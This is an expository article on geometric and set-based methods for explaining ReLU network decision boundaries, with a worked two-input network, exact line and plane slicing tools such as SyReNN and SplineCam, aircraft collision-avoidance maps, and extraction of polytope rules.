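# Geometric and set-based methods for explaining neural network decision boundaries

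## Decision regions, linear regions and a small worked network

Geometric and set-based methods explain a neural network classifier by describing whole sets of inputs. A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a patient's medical record, and assigns it to one of a fixed list of classes. An input of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, and the classifier divides that space among the classes. The methods compute the resulting regions, the borders between them, or simpler shapes that fit inside or around the regions. They borrow from linear optimisation and from formal verification, the practice of proving what a program can and cannot do. Some more familiar explanation methods rate how much each feature of one input contributed to the answer, and others study the network's internal parts.

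### Scores, answers and regions

A neural network classifier computes a score (or logit) for each class and chooses the class with the highest score. Many networks also apply softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023) point out in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, a survey of the geometry of such networks, that softmax keeps the largest score largest. Softmax doesn't change the chosen class, so a geometric description can ignore it.

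The decision region of a class is the set of inputs that the network assigns to that class. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) defines the region of class j as all x with F_j(x) > F_k(x) for every other class k, where F_j(x) is the score of class j at input x. The strict inequality excludes inputs where the two highest scores are equal, and these inputs form the decision boundary. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) state in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* that the boundaries fully describe a classifier, which is true as long as one also knows which class lies on each side.

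Decision regions are useful even though a network can classify any given input, partly because test results leave much of the network's behavior unknown. *Coloring black boxes* (2018) gives the example of two networks that have the same number of errors and the same confusion matrix but can still differ elsewhere in the input space. On a data set of wines, the pair of classes that lies close to the boundary may differ between the two networks, which gives a user who considers some mix-ups more serious than others a reason to prefer one network.

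Paiton and colleagues found that boundaries lie close to ordinary test images in many independent directions, so a correct answer on one image is also weak evidence about images that look almost identical. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) stress in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* that small changes can carry an image across a boundary even when its region is large and connected. A single answer does not show how close the boundary is or whether the region is large and connected.

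Regions can also show how features work together. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, examined a small network that classifies patients as at high or low risk of a heart attack from 13 measurements. The network's output depends in part on a relation between age and cholesterol level. A region with a slanted side can express a trade-off between two features, unlike the box formed by giving each feature its own permitted interval.

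### How ReLU units cut up the input space

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed function to the result z. The hidden layers, which sit between input and output, most often use the function ReLU, max(z, 0), which leaves a positive z unchanged and turns anything else into 0. A unit is on when z is positive and off otherwise.

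A ReLU network is nonlinear only because its units switch on and off. If we fix which units are on, each of those units outputs its weighted sum plus bias, and the others output 0. A combination of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so each score becomes an affine function of the input, meaning a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant. Huchette and colleagues write the whole map as Tx + t, where T is the product of the layers' weight matrices with the rows for switched-off units set to zero.

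An input's activation pattern is the list of which units are on and which are off. A linear region is the set of inputs that share one pattern, and within it a single formula gives the network's output.

The shape of a linear region follows from where the units switch state. A unit in the first hidden layer switches where its weighted sum plus bias equals zero. These points form a line when there are two inputs, a plane when there are three, and in general a flat boundary called a hyperplane. All the points on one side of a hyperplane form a half-space, which a single linear inequality describes. An activation pattern corresponds to one side of every hyperplane, so its linear region is an intersection of half-spaces. This intersection is a polytope, a flat-sided shape that is convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it.

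Not every pattern occurs. The trading firm Jane Street has published drawings of a layer of eight ReLU units with two inputs. On paper there are 2^8 = 256 patterns, but only 37 are possible, because n lines cut a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces, and for n = 8 that is 1 + 8 + 28. (Networks of practical size have far more linear regions than anyone could list.)

A unit in the second layer also makes a flat cut, but in the space of the first layer's outputs. In the input space, that cut is straight within each first-layer region and changes direction at the next, where the first layer's outputs follow a different formula. In an example from *Deep ReLU Programming* (2020), a second-layer unit that receives ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2) − 1 switches along a bent line. The regions stay convex because the new cut is flat within each earlier region, and a flat cut divides a polytope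 into two polytopes. A lemma in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) establishes this for networks of any depth.

We can describe a polytope by listing its inequalities or, if it is bounded, by listing its corners, since it then consists of all their weighted averages. (Many mathematicians use "polytope" only for the bounded case and say "polyhedron" otherwise.) The inequalities make it easy to test whether a point is inside, by substituting its coordinates into each one, while the corners make it easy to find the largest value of an affine function, because some corner always attains it. Converting one list into the other can be infeasible, because the second list may be far longer. A box in n dimensions has 2n inequalities and 2^n corners. With 784 dimensions, one for each pixel of a standard handwritten-digit test image, the box has 1,568 inequalities,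 and the number of corners has 237 digits.

### A network small enough to draw

The following network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, so its input space is the unit square. It has two hidden units and two classes, A and B.

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- score A = h1 + h2
- score B = 0.5

The weights are round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, not learned by training. The network is about the same size as one that Pukowski and Lu (2023) use in *SkelEx and BoundEx* to illustrate their method for drawing ReLU networks. Score B is constant, so the answer is A wherever h1 + h2 exceeds 0.5.

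Unit h1 is active below the diagonal x1 = x2, and unit h2 is active above the other diagonal, x1 + x2 = 1. The diagonals cross at (0.5, 0.5) and cut the square into four triangles of equal area, which are the four linear regions.

| Triangle | Units on | Corners | Score A | Where score A equals 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | none | (0, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | nowhere |
| Bottom | h1 | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) | x1 − x2 | from (0.5, 0) to (0.75, 0.25) |
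| Right | h1, h2 | (1, 0), (1, 1), (0.5, 0.5) | 2x1 − 1 | from (0.75, 0.25) to (0.75, 0.75) |
| Top | h2 | (0, 1), (1, 1), (0.5, 0.5) | x1 + x2 − 1 | from (0.75, 0.75) to (0.5, 1) |

In the right-hand triangle, for instance, both units are on, so score A is (x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2 − 1) = 2x1 − 1. The table describes this triangle by its corners, but it can also be described by the inequalities x1 − x2 > 0, x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 ≤ 1.

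The decision boundary is where a triangle's formula equals 0.5. The left triangle contains none of it, because the score there is 0 throughout. Each of the other three contains one straight piece, and the pieces join end to end into a bent line through (0.5, 0), (0.75, 0.25), (0.75, 0.75) and (0.5, 1). *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) proves the general result that, for two classes, the boundary is a single hyperplane in the space of the last hidden layer, and in the input space it is the union of the pieces that this hyperplane produces in each linear region. Here the hyperplane is the line h1 + h2 = 0.5, which is straight in terms of h1 and h2 and bends only when drawn in terms of x1 and x2.

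Region A lies to the right of the bent line. It consists of a four-sided piece of the right triangle, with area 0.1875, and two small triangles of area 0.0625 each, for a total of 0.3125. It is not convex, because the points (0.6, 0) and (0.6, 1) both have score A equal to 0.6 and belong to class A, but their midpoint, (0.6, 0.5), has a score A of only 0.2 and lies outside the region.

Region B covers the remaining 0.6875 of the square and is convex. At every point score A equals the largest of the four formulas in the table, so the answer is B, or a tie, exactly when all four are at most 0.5. Within the square that comes to three inequalities:

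- x1 − x2 ≤ 0.5
- x1 ≤ 0.75
- x1 + x2 ≤ 1.5

Region B together with its boundary is therefore a single polytope with six corners. It has this simple shape because both hidden units in this network raise score A. In general, a decision region is a union of polytopes, one or more from each linear region it touches, and can have any number of dents or separate parts.

A linear region is a set of inputs where the network applies the same formula, whereas a decision region is a set of inputs that receive the same class. The right triangle has one formula but contains both classes, and region A, which has one class, spans three formulas. Many borders between linear regions don't separate different classes. For example, the lower left half of the diagonal x1 = x2, from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), separates two linear regions but has class B on both sides. Pukowski and Lu found that most of the lines in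 the small trained networks they drew played no role in forming the decision boundary. For this reason, *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* (2023) measures a classifier's complexity by the number of flat pieces in its boundary instead of its linear regions, and compares a boundary of 491 pieces with one of 254. The worked network has three boundary pieces and four linear regions.

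Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions of "linear region" in use that do not agree. Some authors define a region by its activation pattern, as above. Others use the function alone. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, define a linear region as a largest connected set on which the function is linear. The counts differ when neighbouring patterns produce the same formula. Stargalla and colleagues give a network with six hidden units that has seven activation patterns. Two of these occur only along a line, which leaves five regions with any area. Merging those that share a formula reduces the count to four if the merged regions must be convex and to three if not. In the worked network, the four formulas all differ and all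 six definitions give four regions.

Two test points will be useful:

- p = (0.9, 0.5). Both units are on, with h1 = h2 = 0.4. Score A is 0.8, which beats score B by a margin of 0.3.
- q = (0.7, 0.1). Only h1 is on, at 0.6. Score A is 0.6 and the margin is 0.1.

Both points are in class A, but the network computes a different formula near each. Near p the formula is 2x1 − 1, so small changes in x2 have no effect. Near q it is x1 − x2, so raising x2 reduces the margin as much as lowering x1 by the same amount. Margins also differ from distances to the boundary. The margin at p is three times the margin at q, but p is only about twice as far from the boundary. The nearest boundary point to p is (0.75, 0.5), which is 0.15 away, and the nearest to q is (0.65, 0.15), about 0.07 away.

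One could read all this from the weights of a network with two hidden units, but different weights can produce the same function, as Humayun and colleagues note. For example, doubling the input weights of h1, so that it computes ReLU(2x1 − 2x2), and halving its weight in score A changes the weights in two layers but leaves every score, region and boundary the same.

### Images, preimages and approximations

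The image of a set of inputs is the set of all outputs the network produces from those inputs. Verification researchers usually call this the reachable set, or reach set, as in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026). The image of the whole unit square is the set of all score pairs with A between 0 and 1 and B equal to 0.5.

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that the network maps into it. *PREMAP* (2024) keeps only the inputs within a chosen box, which for the worked network is the unit square. A decision region is a preimage. For example, region A is the preimage of the outputs in which score A exceeds score B. Finding a preimage is harder than computing an output because a network is not one-to-one. Montúfar and colleagues compare each layer to a folding sheet because it lays separate parts of its input on top of one another. In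 the worked network, every point of the left triangle gives h1 = h2 = 0, so the preimage of that pair is an entire triangle.

For all but small networks, finding exact images and preimages usually takes too much computation. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) treats the exact preimage as intractable and uses simpler shapes with a guarantee instead. An over-approximation is guaranteed to contain the true set, and an under-approximation is guaranteed to lie inside it. The strip x1 > 0.75 is an under-approximation of region A that covers 0.25 of the region's area of 0.3125 and misses q. The half-square x1 > 0.5 is an over-approximation that includes some points of class B, such as (0.6, 0.5). These two shapes are enough to be certain that every input in the strip gets the answer A and that no input with x1 below 0.5 does. Classifying the inputs in between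 requires running the network or finding a tighter shape.

This network has only two inputs, so we can work out everything about it with a pencil and ruler. Nobody can draw the regions of a network with 784 inputs, so people ask narrower questions. Where does the boundary lie on a chosen line or plane through the input space? Which outputs are possible if each feature of p may change by a small amount? Which inputs lead to the answer A? How much can x1 or x2 change from its value at q before the answer becomes B?

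## Exact decision boundaries on a line or a plane

A program can compute exactly where the decision boundary lies on a chosen line or plane in the input space, even for an image classifier with thousands of inputs. It finds every linear region that the line or plane passes through and solves for the boundary inside each one, so it cannot miss a small region by testing too few points. The user has to choose the line or plane, and the program finds nothing outside it.

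### Why a slice costs so little

Along a straight line, the weighted sum in a first-layer unit changes at a constant rate, so it passes through zero at most once. A first layer of d units therefore divides the line into at most d + 1 pieces, whereas it could have up to 2^d activation patterns over the whole input space.

In a plane, each unit cuts along a line, and the limit on the number of pieces grows faster with the number of units than it does in one dimension. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general bound that n hyperplanes divide a D-dimensional region into at most C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + ... + C(n, D) pieces, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For 100 units, this allows 101 pieces on a line, 5,051 on a plane and about 19 trillion in ten dimensions.

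Later layers cut each piece again. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) introduced ExactLine, a method for lines, and showed that l ReLU layers of d units each split a line into at most on the order of d^l pieces. The true count is usually far lower, because most units stay on or stay off along the whole line. ExactLine often took seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units.

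The number of input features matters much less, because a plane through the space of 784-pixel images is still two-dimensional. A program needs all 784 coordinates only for the corners of the pieces.

### Cutting a line

ExactLine starts with the segment between two inputs, Q and R. Suppose a first-layer unit has a weighted sum plus bias of u at Q and v at R. If u and v have opposite signs, the unit switches u/(u − v) of the way from Q to R. ExactLine computes this fraction for every unit in the layer and sorts the switching points along the segment.

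Between two neighbouring switching points, no unit in the layer changes state, so the layer's outputs move along a straight segment. The program can therefore repeat the calculation for the next layer, using the values at the two ends of each piece. After the last layer, every score is affine on every piece, and so is the difference between any two scores. The same fraction therefore gives the point where two scores tie. With more than two classes, a tie belongs to the decision boundary only if no third score is higher.

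In the worked network, the horizontal line through q runs from (0, 0.1) to (1, 0.1). The weighted sum for h1 is −0.1 at the left end and 0.9 at the right, so h1 switches on at x1 = 0.1. For h2 the values are −0.9 and 0.1, so it switches on at x1 = 0.9. These two points divide the line into three pieces, on which score A is 0, x1 − 0.1 and 2x1 − 1. On the middle piece, the margin of A over B rises from −0.5 to 0.3. It reaches zero 0.5/0.8 of the way along that piece, at (0.6, 0.1). The line is in class B to the left of that point and in class A to the right.

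Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate the method with an invented loan network that takes a person's age and income and outputs an approval score and an extra premium. They follow someone whose income rises steadily from $30,000 at age 20 to $50,000 at age 30. ExactLine cuts this path at ages 23⅓ and 26⅔. The approval score is zero until the first cut and then starts to rise, while the premium falls until it reaches zero at the second cut. These two ages and three formulas, one for each segment, describe the network's output at every point on the path.

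The pieces can also test a claim about how networks behave. One well-known explanation of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify them, assumes that the network is close to linear between an image and its altered copy. Sotoudeh and Thakur computed the pieces on such lines and found many of them. The network's slope at the original image differed from its slope further along the line by more than 250% on average, so the assumption failed for the networks they tested. Networks trained to resist such alterations had up to five times fewer pieces over the same distance. (The pieces also gave the first exact values of integrated gradients, a feature-importance score.)

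### Cutting a polygon

The same two researchers extended the approach to planes in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019) and then built a tool for it, which Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) describe in *SyReNN*. The user supplies a polygon as a list of its corners in order. For each layer, the program keeps a queue of polygons and repeats these steps:

1. Take a polygon from the queue and compute every unit's weighted sum at every corner.
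2. If some unit is positive at one corner and negative at another, find the two points where its cut crosses the polygon's edges. Split the polygon there and return both parts to the queue.
3. If no unit changes sign, set the polygon aside for the next layer.

Checking the corners is enough because the weighted sums are affine on each polygon and so reach their extremes at corners.

For the worked network, the program starts with the whole unit square. The cut for h1 runs along the diagonal x1 = x2 and leaves two triangles. The lower one has corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), where the weighted sum for h2 is −1, 0 and 1. The cut for h2 therefore runs from (1, 0) to the midpoint of the opposite edge, (0.5, 0.5), and separates the bottom triangle from the right one. In the right triangle, the program compares the two scores at the corners. A's score is higher by 0.5 at (1, 0) and (1, 1) and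 lower by 0.5 at (0.5, 0.5), so the scores tie halfway along two edges, at (0.75, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.75). The straight line between these points is the middle piece of the boundary.

SyReNN stores corners instead of inequalities because it can send a corner through a layer by multiplying it by the weight matrix. Doing the same to a list of inequalities requires a much slower procedure for eliminating variables. In a longer version of *SyReNN*, Sotoudeh, Tao and Thakur tried this procedure with a standard program, which took more than 0.1 seconds to move a single polygon through one layer. SyReNN processed a whole slice with more than 30,000 regions in about that time.

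SyReNN's results are exact except for rounding errors. It uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so a corner may be slightly misplaced. Users who need a strict guarantee can recompute the result with exact fractions.

### What exact plots showed about an aircraft network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Its neural networks have 300 hidden units each and take five inputs that describe the positions and velocities of two aircraft. The output is one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. If we fix the speeds and the other aircraft's heading, the two remaining inputs give the other aircraft's position. A slice is then a map of the sky around one's own aircraft, where the colour of each point shows the advisory given when the other aircraft is there.

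Sotoudeh and Thakur first plotted this map as a grid of exact lines. On one line, where the other aircraft approaches head-on, they found a stretch of "strong left" inside an area that was otherwise "weak left". A plot of the same line from a finite sample of points missed this stretch. They also found a large area behind the aircraft where an intruder on the left produced a "weak left" advisory, which is a turn towards the intruder. The sampled map was too coarse to show most of this behaviour. A denser sample would have caught these cases, but nobody knows in advance how dense a sample has to be.

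The plots locate an odd advisory precisely, but a person still has to judge whether it is a fault. They also cover one advisory at a time rather than a whole encounter, so they don't show that a collision would follow.

Sotoudeh and Thakur used the exact shape of the regions to correct them, changing the network's weights in three separate repairs. One removed pockets of strong turns from areas of weak ones, another removed the band of "weak left" behind the aircraft, and a third made the map more symmetrical. For a suitably modified kind of network, correcting the answer at the corners of each linear region corrects it everywhere on the slice, so a requirement about infinitely many inputs can be met by correcting a finite number of points.

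They also compared SyReNN with DeepPoly, a tool that computes guaranteed limits on the scores for a whole block of inputs. If the limits for two classes overlap, DeepPoly cannot determine which class scores higher. It could not determine the winning class anywhere when run on the whole slice at once, so the researchers divided the slice into a grid and ran DeepPoly on each cell. The table gives the range of times over eight slices with different speeds and headings. The longer version of the paper repeated the comparison with a newer version of SyReNN on a different computer.

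| Method | Pieces or cells | Seconds per slice (2021) | Seconds per slice (longer version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyReNN | 30,769 to 38,965 | 10.2 to 13.0 | 0.09 to 0.12 |
| DeepPoly, 25 × 25 grid | 625 | 8.2 to 9.8 | 24.9 to 27.8 |
| DeepPoly, 55 × 55 grid | 3,025 | 39.0 to 46.7 | 118.3 to 132.4 |
| DeepPoly, 100 × 100 grid | 10,000 | 127.5 to 152.5 | 389.7 to 436.9 |

In the 2021 test, DeepPoly was slightly faster than SyReNN on the coarsest grid, but it left most of the interesting part of the map undecided. Even the finest grid gave only an approximate boundary, which took more than ten times as long to compute as the exact one. The comparison favours SyReNN because the task is two-dimensional. DeepPoly can also handle blocks of inputs in which all the features vary, which SyReNN's algorithm for polygons cannot.

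Image classifiers produce many more pieces. Sotoudeh and colleagues took three drawings of the digit 5 as the corners of a triangle and plotted how networks classified every blend of the three. A network with 210 units had 7,852 pieces in the triangle, and one with 3,000 units had 665,990. The larger plot took 78 seconds on an ordinary processor and 3.7 seconds with a graphics card. The number of units is only a rough guide to the number of pieces. On a slice through colour photographs, a nine-layer network with 1,810 units had about 1.5 million pieces, five times as many as a six-layer network with 3,000 units.

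### SplineCam

SplineCam (Humayun et al., 2023) also works through a polygon layer by layer, but it finds the pieces by first writing each deeper unit's cut as an equation in the input.

Take one linear region formed by the earlier layers. Within it, those layers compute Ax + b for some matrix A and vector b. A unit in the next layer with weights w and bias c switches where

w · (Ax + b) + c = 0.

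Multiplying this out gives (Aᵀw) · x + (w · b + c) = 0, the equation of a hyperplane in the input space. This equation is valid only inside the region that A and b came from, so the program keeps the part of the hyperplane in that region and repeats the calculation in neighboring regions, where A and b are different. The same calculation at the last layer gives the decision boundary.

In the right triangle of the worked network, for example, h1 = x1 − x2 and h2 = x1 + x2 − 1, so A has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), and b is (0, −1). In terms of the hidden units, the boundary is h1 + h2 − 0.5 = 0, so w is (1, 1) and c is −0.5. The formula gives 2x1 − 1.5 = 0, or x1 = 0.75.

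Once it has the cuts for a layer, SplineCam finds the pieces they enclose. It builds a graph whose nodes are the crossing points and whose edges are the stretches of line between them. Each piece of the slice is bounded by a closed loop in this graph. To find one, the program picks an edge on the outside of the polygon, removes it, and searches for the shortest remaining route between its two ends. The route and the edge together enclose a piece. The program then repeats the search from each edge of the route. It can use an inner edge twice, once in each direction, because an inner edge borders a piece on each side.

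In the worked network, the graph has five nodes, which are the four corners of the square and its centre. If we remove the bottom side, the shortest route between its ends goes through the centre, and this route and the removed side form the bottom triangle. The edge from the centre to (1, 0) then leads to the right triangle, and two more searches find the other two triangles.

Humayun and colleagues observed that the pieces in their slices had four corners on average, whatever the architecture or training data. Gaines and Bi (2026) later proved in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that, for almost all choices of weights, the average number of faces per linear region is at most twice the number of input dimensions and approaches that limit as the network grows. A ReLU network restricted to a plane has two inputs, so its limit is four, consistent with the observed average.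 This helps reduce the computation needed for the loop search, since most loops are short.

SplineCam's running time depends heavily on the network. For a one-layer network with 1,000 units, 8,002 inputs and random weights, it found 132,569 regions in 134 seconds. For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, it took about seven minutes to find about 1,000 regions. SplineCam's implementation replaces max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch of an image, with averaging, so its VGG results describe altered versions of those networks. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) lists the lack of max pooling and the restriction to two dimensions as notable limitations. ExactLine and SyReNN both support max pooling.

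#### Counting regions and drawing boundary images

Humayun and colleagues compared fully connected and convolutional networks by counting the linear regions in one slice for each data set. In a fully connected network, every unit receives every output of the previous layer. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at many places in an image.

| Data set | Fully connected (44,860 parameters) | Convolutional (39,780 parameters) |
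|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 318 | 8,814 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 1,364 | 28,222 |

The convolutional networks had fewer parameters but more than 20 times as many regions. The researchers attribute this to weight reuse, which lets one set of weights make many cuts. The number of regions measures how finely the network divides the slice, not how complicated the decision boundary is.

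SplineCam can also pick points on the boundary and display them as images. On the clothing data, images from the boundary between tops and trousers had features of both, which Humayun and colleagues took as a sign that the network had placed the boundary well. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because every point on a plane through three images is a weighted combination of those images. A point between a top and a pair of trousers will therefore tend to look like both, wherever the network places the boundary. The digits gave a more useful result. Some images on the boundary between 2 and 3 were clearly 3s, which suggests the boundary was too close to the 3s. The network also misclassified one of the 3s on that slice as a 2.

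Researchers still use SplineCam to look at small networks. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) includes a SplineCam picture of a four-layer network. Gaines and Bi point out that in such pictures the bent line of a single deeper unit can cross itself or consist of separate parts.

#### Networks with only two inputs

If a network has only two inputs, a polygon can cover the whole space of interest. Pukowski and Lu wrote SkelEx and BoundEx for this case. SkelEx describes the output of each unit as a set of flat tiles with a value at every corner. To apply ReLU, it cuts each tile where the value is zero and sets the negative part to zero. To form the next layer's weighted sums, it overlays the tilings and adds the values. It also merges neighbouring tiles that share a formula to limit their number. BoundEx then compares the class scores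 on each tile and joins neighbouring areas with the same predicted class.

The resulting set of polygons can replace the network, because a point can be classified by checking which polygon contains it. Pukowski and Lu tested the method on toy data and a data set about balance scales. The balance-scale data has four features, which they reduced to two by multiplying weight by distance on each side of the scale. This worked because those two products determine which way a scale tips, but most classification problems have no such pair of features.

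### What a slice leaves out

A slice can be exactly right and still give a misleading impression of the region it cuts. Three vertical lines through the worked network show how:

- At x1 = 0.4, every point is in class B, and the line contains no boundary at all.
- At x1 = 0.6, the answer is A for x2 below 0.1, B between 0.1 and 0.9, and A again above 0.9. Region A seems to have two separate parts, but they join further to the right.
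- At x1 = 0.8, every point is in class A.

Someone who saw only the first line could conclude that the network always answers B. Checking other lines is easy with two inputs, but a space with 784 dimensions has too many planes to inspect.

The boundary can also move off the slice during training. Humayun and colleagues tracked a network as it learned to distinguish tabby cats from Egyptian cats. On one slice, the boundary changed little between the 50th and 100th passes through the data, and by the 150th it no longer crossed the slice. The plot shows that the network then assigned every point on the slice to the same class, but not where the boundary went.

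The choice of plane affects how curved a boundary appears. Paiton and colleagues describe SplineCam's planes as hand-picked, and they found that boundaries curve more sharply in the directions where they are closest to an image than in random directions. A random plane through an image can therefore make the boundary look flatter than it is in the directions where a small change is most likely to change the network's answer.

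Whether the points on a slice mean anything depends on the kind of input. In the aircraft maps, every point stands for a position another aircraft could occupy. A blend of three drawings of a 5, by contrast, may look like overlapping ink that no one would write, and a network's error there is weak evidence of how it classifies real handwriting. Some slices through image space do have a clear meaning. Sotoudeh and colleagues use the line from a clear image of a digit to a foggy version of it, and every point on that line shows the digit with some amount of fog.

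Humayun and colleagues tested how much the choice of plane matters. They placed 20 small squares at random angles around each of five training images and measured the linear regions of a VGG11 network, a smaller relative of VGG16, inside every square. The average region area varied little from one angle to another. Its standard deviation across angles was 13 to 30 times smaller than the largest standard deviation of region areas within a single square. They concluded that one slice might be enough to describe the regions around an image.

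That comparison is less reassuring than it looks. An average over many regions nearly always varies less than the individual regions do, so some of the difference would appear even if the angle mattered. It also covered only one network and five images. Most importantly, it measured the size of linear regions, not the position of the decision boundary. Two planes through an image can have regions of the same average size while one contains a boundary close to the image and the other contains none.

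### Going beyond two dimensions

To go beyond two dimensions, Sotoudeh and colleagues wrote a general version of their algorithm that cuts a shape by first cutting each of its faces. They found that keeping track of all the faces, edges and corners was impractical in higher dimensions. A polygon avoids this problem because the order of its corners determines its edges, but they knew of no equally compact way to store a shape with more dimensions.

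AffineLens goes back to using inequalities, with linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of an affine function subject to linear inequalities. The user specifies a bounded region of the input space and a starting point. For each layer, the program finds which units switch somewhere in the region and writes down the inequalities for the piece that contains the starting point. It then checks each side of that piece for a neighbouring piece and continues outwards until it finds no new ones. Wei and colleagues prove that this search finds every piece with nonzero volume. The method also supports pooling and other common kinds of layer, so it is more general than SplineCam in architecture as well as in dimension. Another recent tool, *Hyperlyve* (2026), enumerates regions in parallel to certify that a system is stable.

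These tools are not restricted to a plane, but the number of pieces still grows. AffineLens may need to test every piece against every unit that switches in the region. The layer of 100 units can have at most 19 trillion pieces in ten dimensions, which would require about two quadrillion linear programs. Real networks usually have far fewer pieces, and choosing a smaller region reduces the work because fewer units switch in it.

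## Turning a network's polytopes into rules

A ReLU network applies a single linear formula within each of its linear regions, which are polytopes, so a program can describe the region around any input as a list of linear inequalities. If the program adds the inequalities under which the predicted class scores highest, the list becomes a rule, and every input that satisfies it gets the same prediction. Unlike a slice, the rule lets all the features vary, but it applies only within one polytope, and a network may have millions of them.

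### Early work on threshold networks

Melnik and Pollack (1999) extracted polytopes from networks of threshold units, which output 1 when their weighted sum plus bias is positive and 0 otherwise. The answer of such a network is constant on each piece that the first layer's hyperplanes cut out, so a decision region is a union of whole pieces. Their program works out where the hyperplanes cross, which gives every possible corner and edge of a region. It keeps a corner or edge only if all the hyperplanes that meet there form part of the decision boundary nearby. (They trained the networks with smooth units and then treated these as thresholds, so the polytopes describe the threshold version exactly and the trained network only approximately.)

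One network with 80 hidden units learned to recognize points inside a circle of radius 1. Its decision region near the origin was a many-sided, nearly circular polygon. The program also found regions at least 50 units away that the network classified as inside the circle, which a test on points near the circle would have missed.

For networks with more than three inputs, Melnik and Pollack drew a box around each region and read the sides of the box as a rule. The box over-approximates the region, so an input inside it may still belong to the other class. In one example, a network with 100 hidden units was trained to recognize a four-dimensional sphere centered on the origin. Its box ran from −4.45 to 6.47 along the first input and from −7.93 to 6.07 along the fourth. A true sphere would have the same symmetrical range along every input, so the network had learned a lopsided shape.

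Melnik and Pollack also examined a network with 40 hidden units that predicted the direction of the S&P 500 index from three economic inputs. It was right more than 80% of the time on its training data. The network had 28 separate decision regions among those data, and 23 of them fitted in boxes with a volume below one. They concluded from the regions' shapes alone that the network had enclosed scattered data points and would probably do badly on new data.

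### OpenBox

A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum when it is active, so each polytope of a ReLU network has a linear formula and can contain more than one class. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenBox, which records both the formula and the polytope.

OpenBox computes the activation pattern of each training input. For each new pattern, it stores the linear classifier that the network applies under that pattern, along with one inequality per hidden unit that an input must satisfy for the unit to stay on or off, as it is in the pattern. OpenBox ignores polytopes that contain no training input, so its running time grows with the amount of data and not with the number of possible patterns.

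The stored linear classifier and inequalities together explain an answer. The classifier's coefficients show how much each feature counts towards each class, and the inequalities' coefficients show which features place the input in this polytope.

Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox on small networks that distinguished ankle boots from bags, or coats from pullovers, in 784-pixel images. Each network had ten hidden units and so 1,024 possible patterns, but OpenBox found only 78 for boots and bags and 23 for coats and pullovers. They then trained new versions whose weights had to be non-negative and mostly zero, which had 3 and 18 patterns respectively.

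In the new coat and pullover network, a single polytope contained 7,874 of the 8,000 training images. Four inequalities describe it, each requiring one unit to be on. The linear classifier inside it classified 89.4% of those images correctly. Logistic regression, which fits one linear classifier to all the data, reached 84.7% on the full training set. Chu and colleagues suggest that the network moves a few difficult images into other polytopes, which makes the rest easier to separate.

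But 126 images are too few to explain the difference, so the network had mostly just found a better linear classifier. Even if that classifier were wrong on all 126, it would still be right on 88% of the full training set.

### Answering "why"

Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, use polytopes to answer questions about networks that choose actions for autonomous systems. To explain why a network chose a class for a given input, their algorithm takes these steps:

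1. Run the network on the input and record the activation pattern.
2. Write one inequality for each hidden unit, according to whether it is on or off.
3. For every other class, add an inequality that makes the chosen class score higher.
4. Test each inequality by setting it aside and using a linear program to see whether the others allow any point that violates it. If they don't, delete it.
5. Return the remaining inequalities.

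At the test point p = (0.9, 0.5) in the worked network, both units are on, which gives x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 > 1. Score A is 2x1 − 1 in this region, and it exceeds 0.5 when x1 > 0.75. The sides of the unit square add four more inequalities, for a total of seven.

The algorithm can delete three of them. For example, x2 ≤ 1 is redundant because x2 is less than x1 and x1 is at most 1. On the other hand, x1 > x2 has to stay, because without it the point (0.8, 0.9) would satisfy the list even though it lies in another triangle. The finished rule for "why A?" is:

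- x1 > 0.75
- x1 > x2
- x1 + x2 > 1
- x1 ≤ 1

It describes a four-sided shape with corners (0.75, 0.25), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0.75, 0.75) and an area of 0.1875.

Woods and colleagues call such a list a minimally complete explanation. It is a minimal description of the polytope, but a shorter rule can guarantee the same answer. Within the unit square, x1 > 0.75 alone guarantees class A, because score A is the largest of the network's four formulas and so never falls below 2x1 − 1. This rule also covers parts of the bottom and top triangles. The inequalities x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 > 1 only determine which formula the network uses. To find such shorter rules in larger networks, a program has to prove that a rule holds across many polytopes at once.

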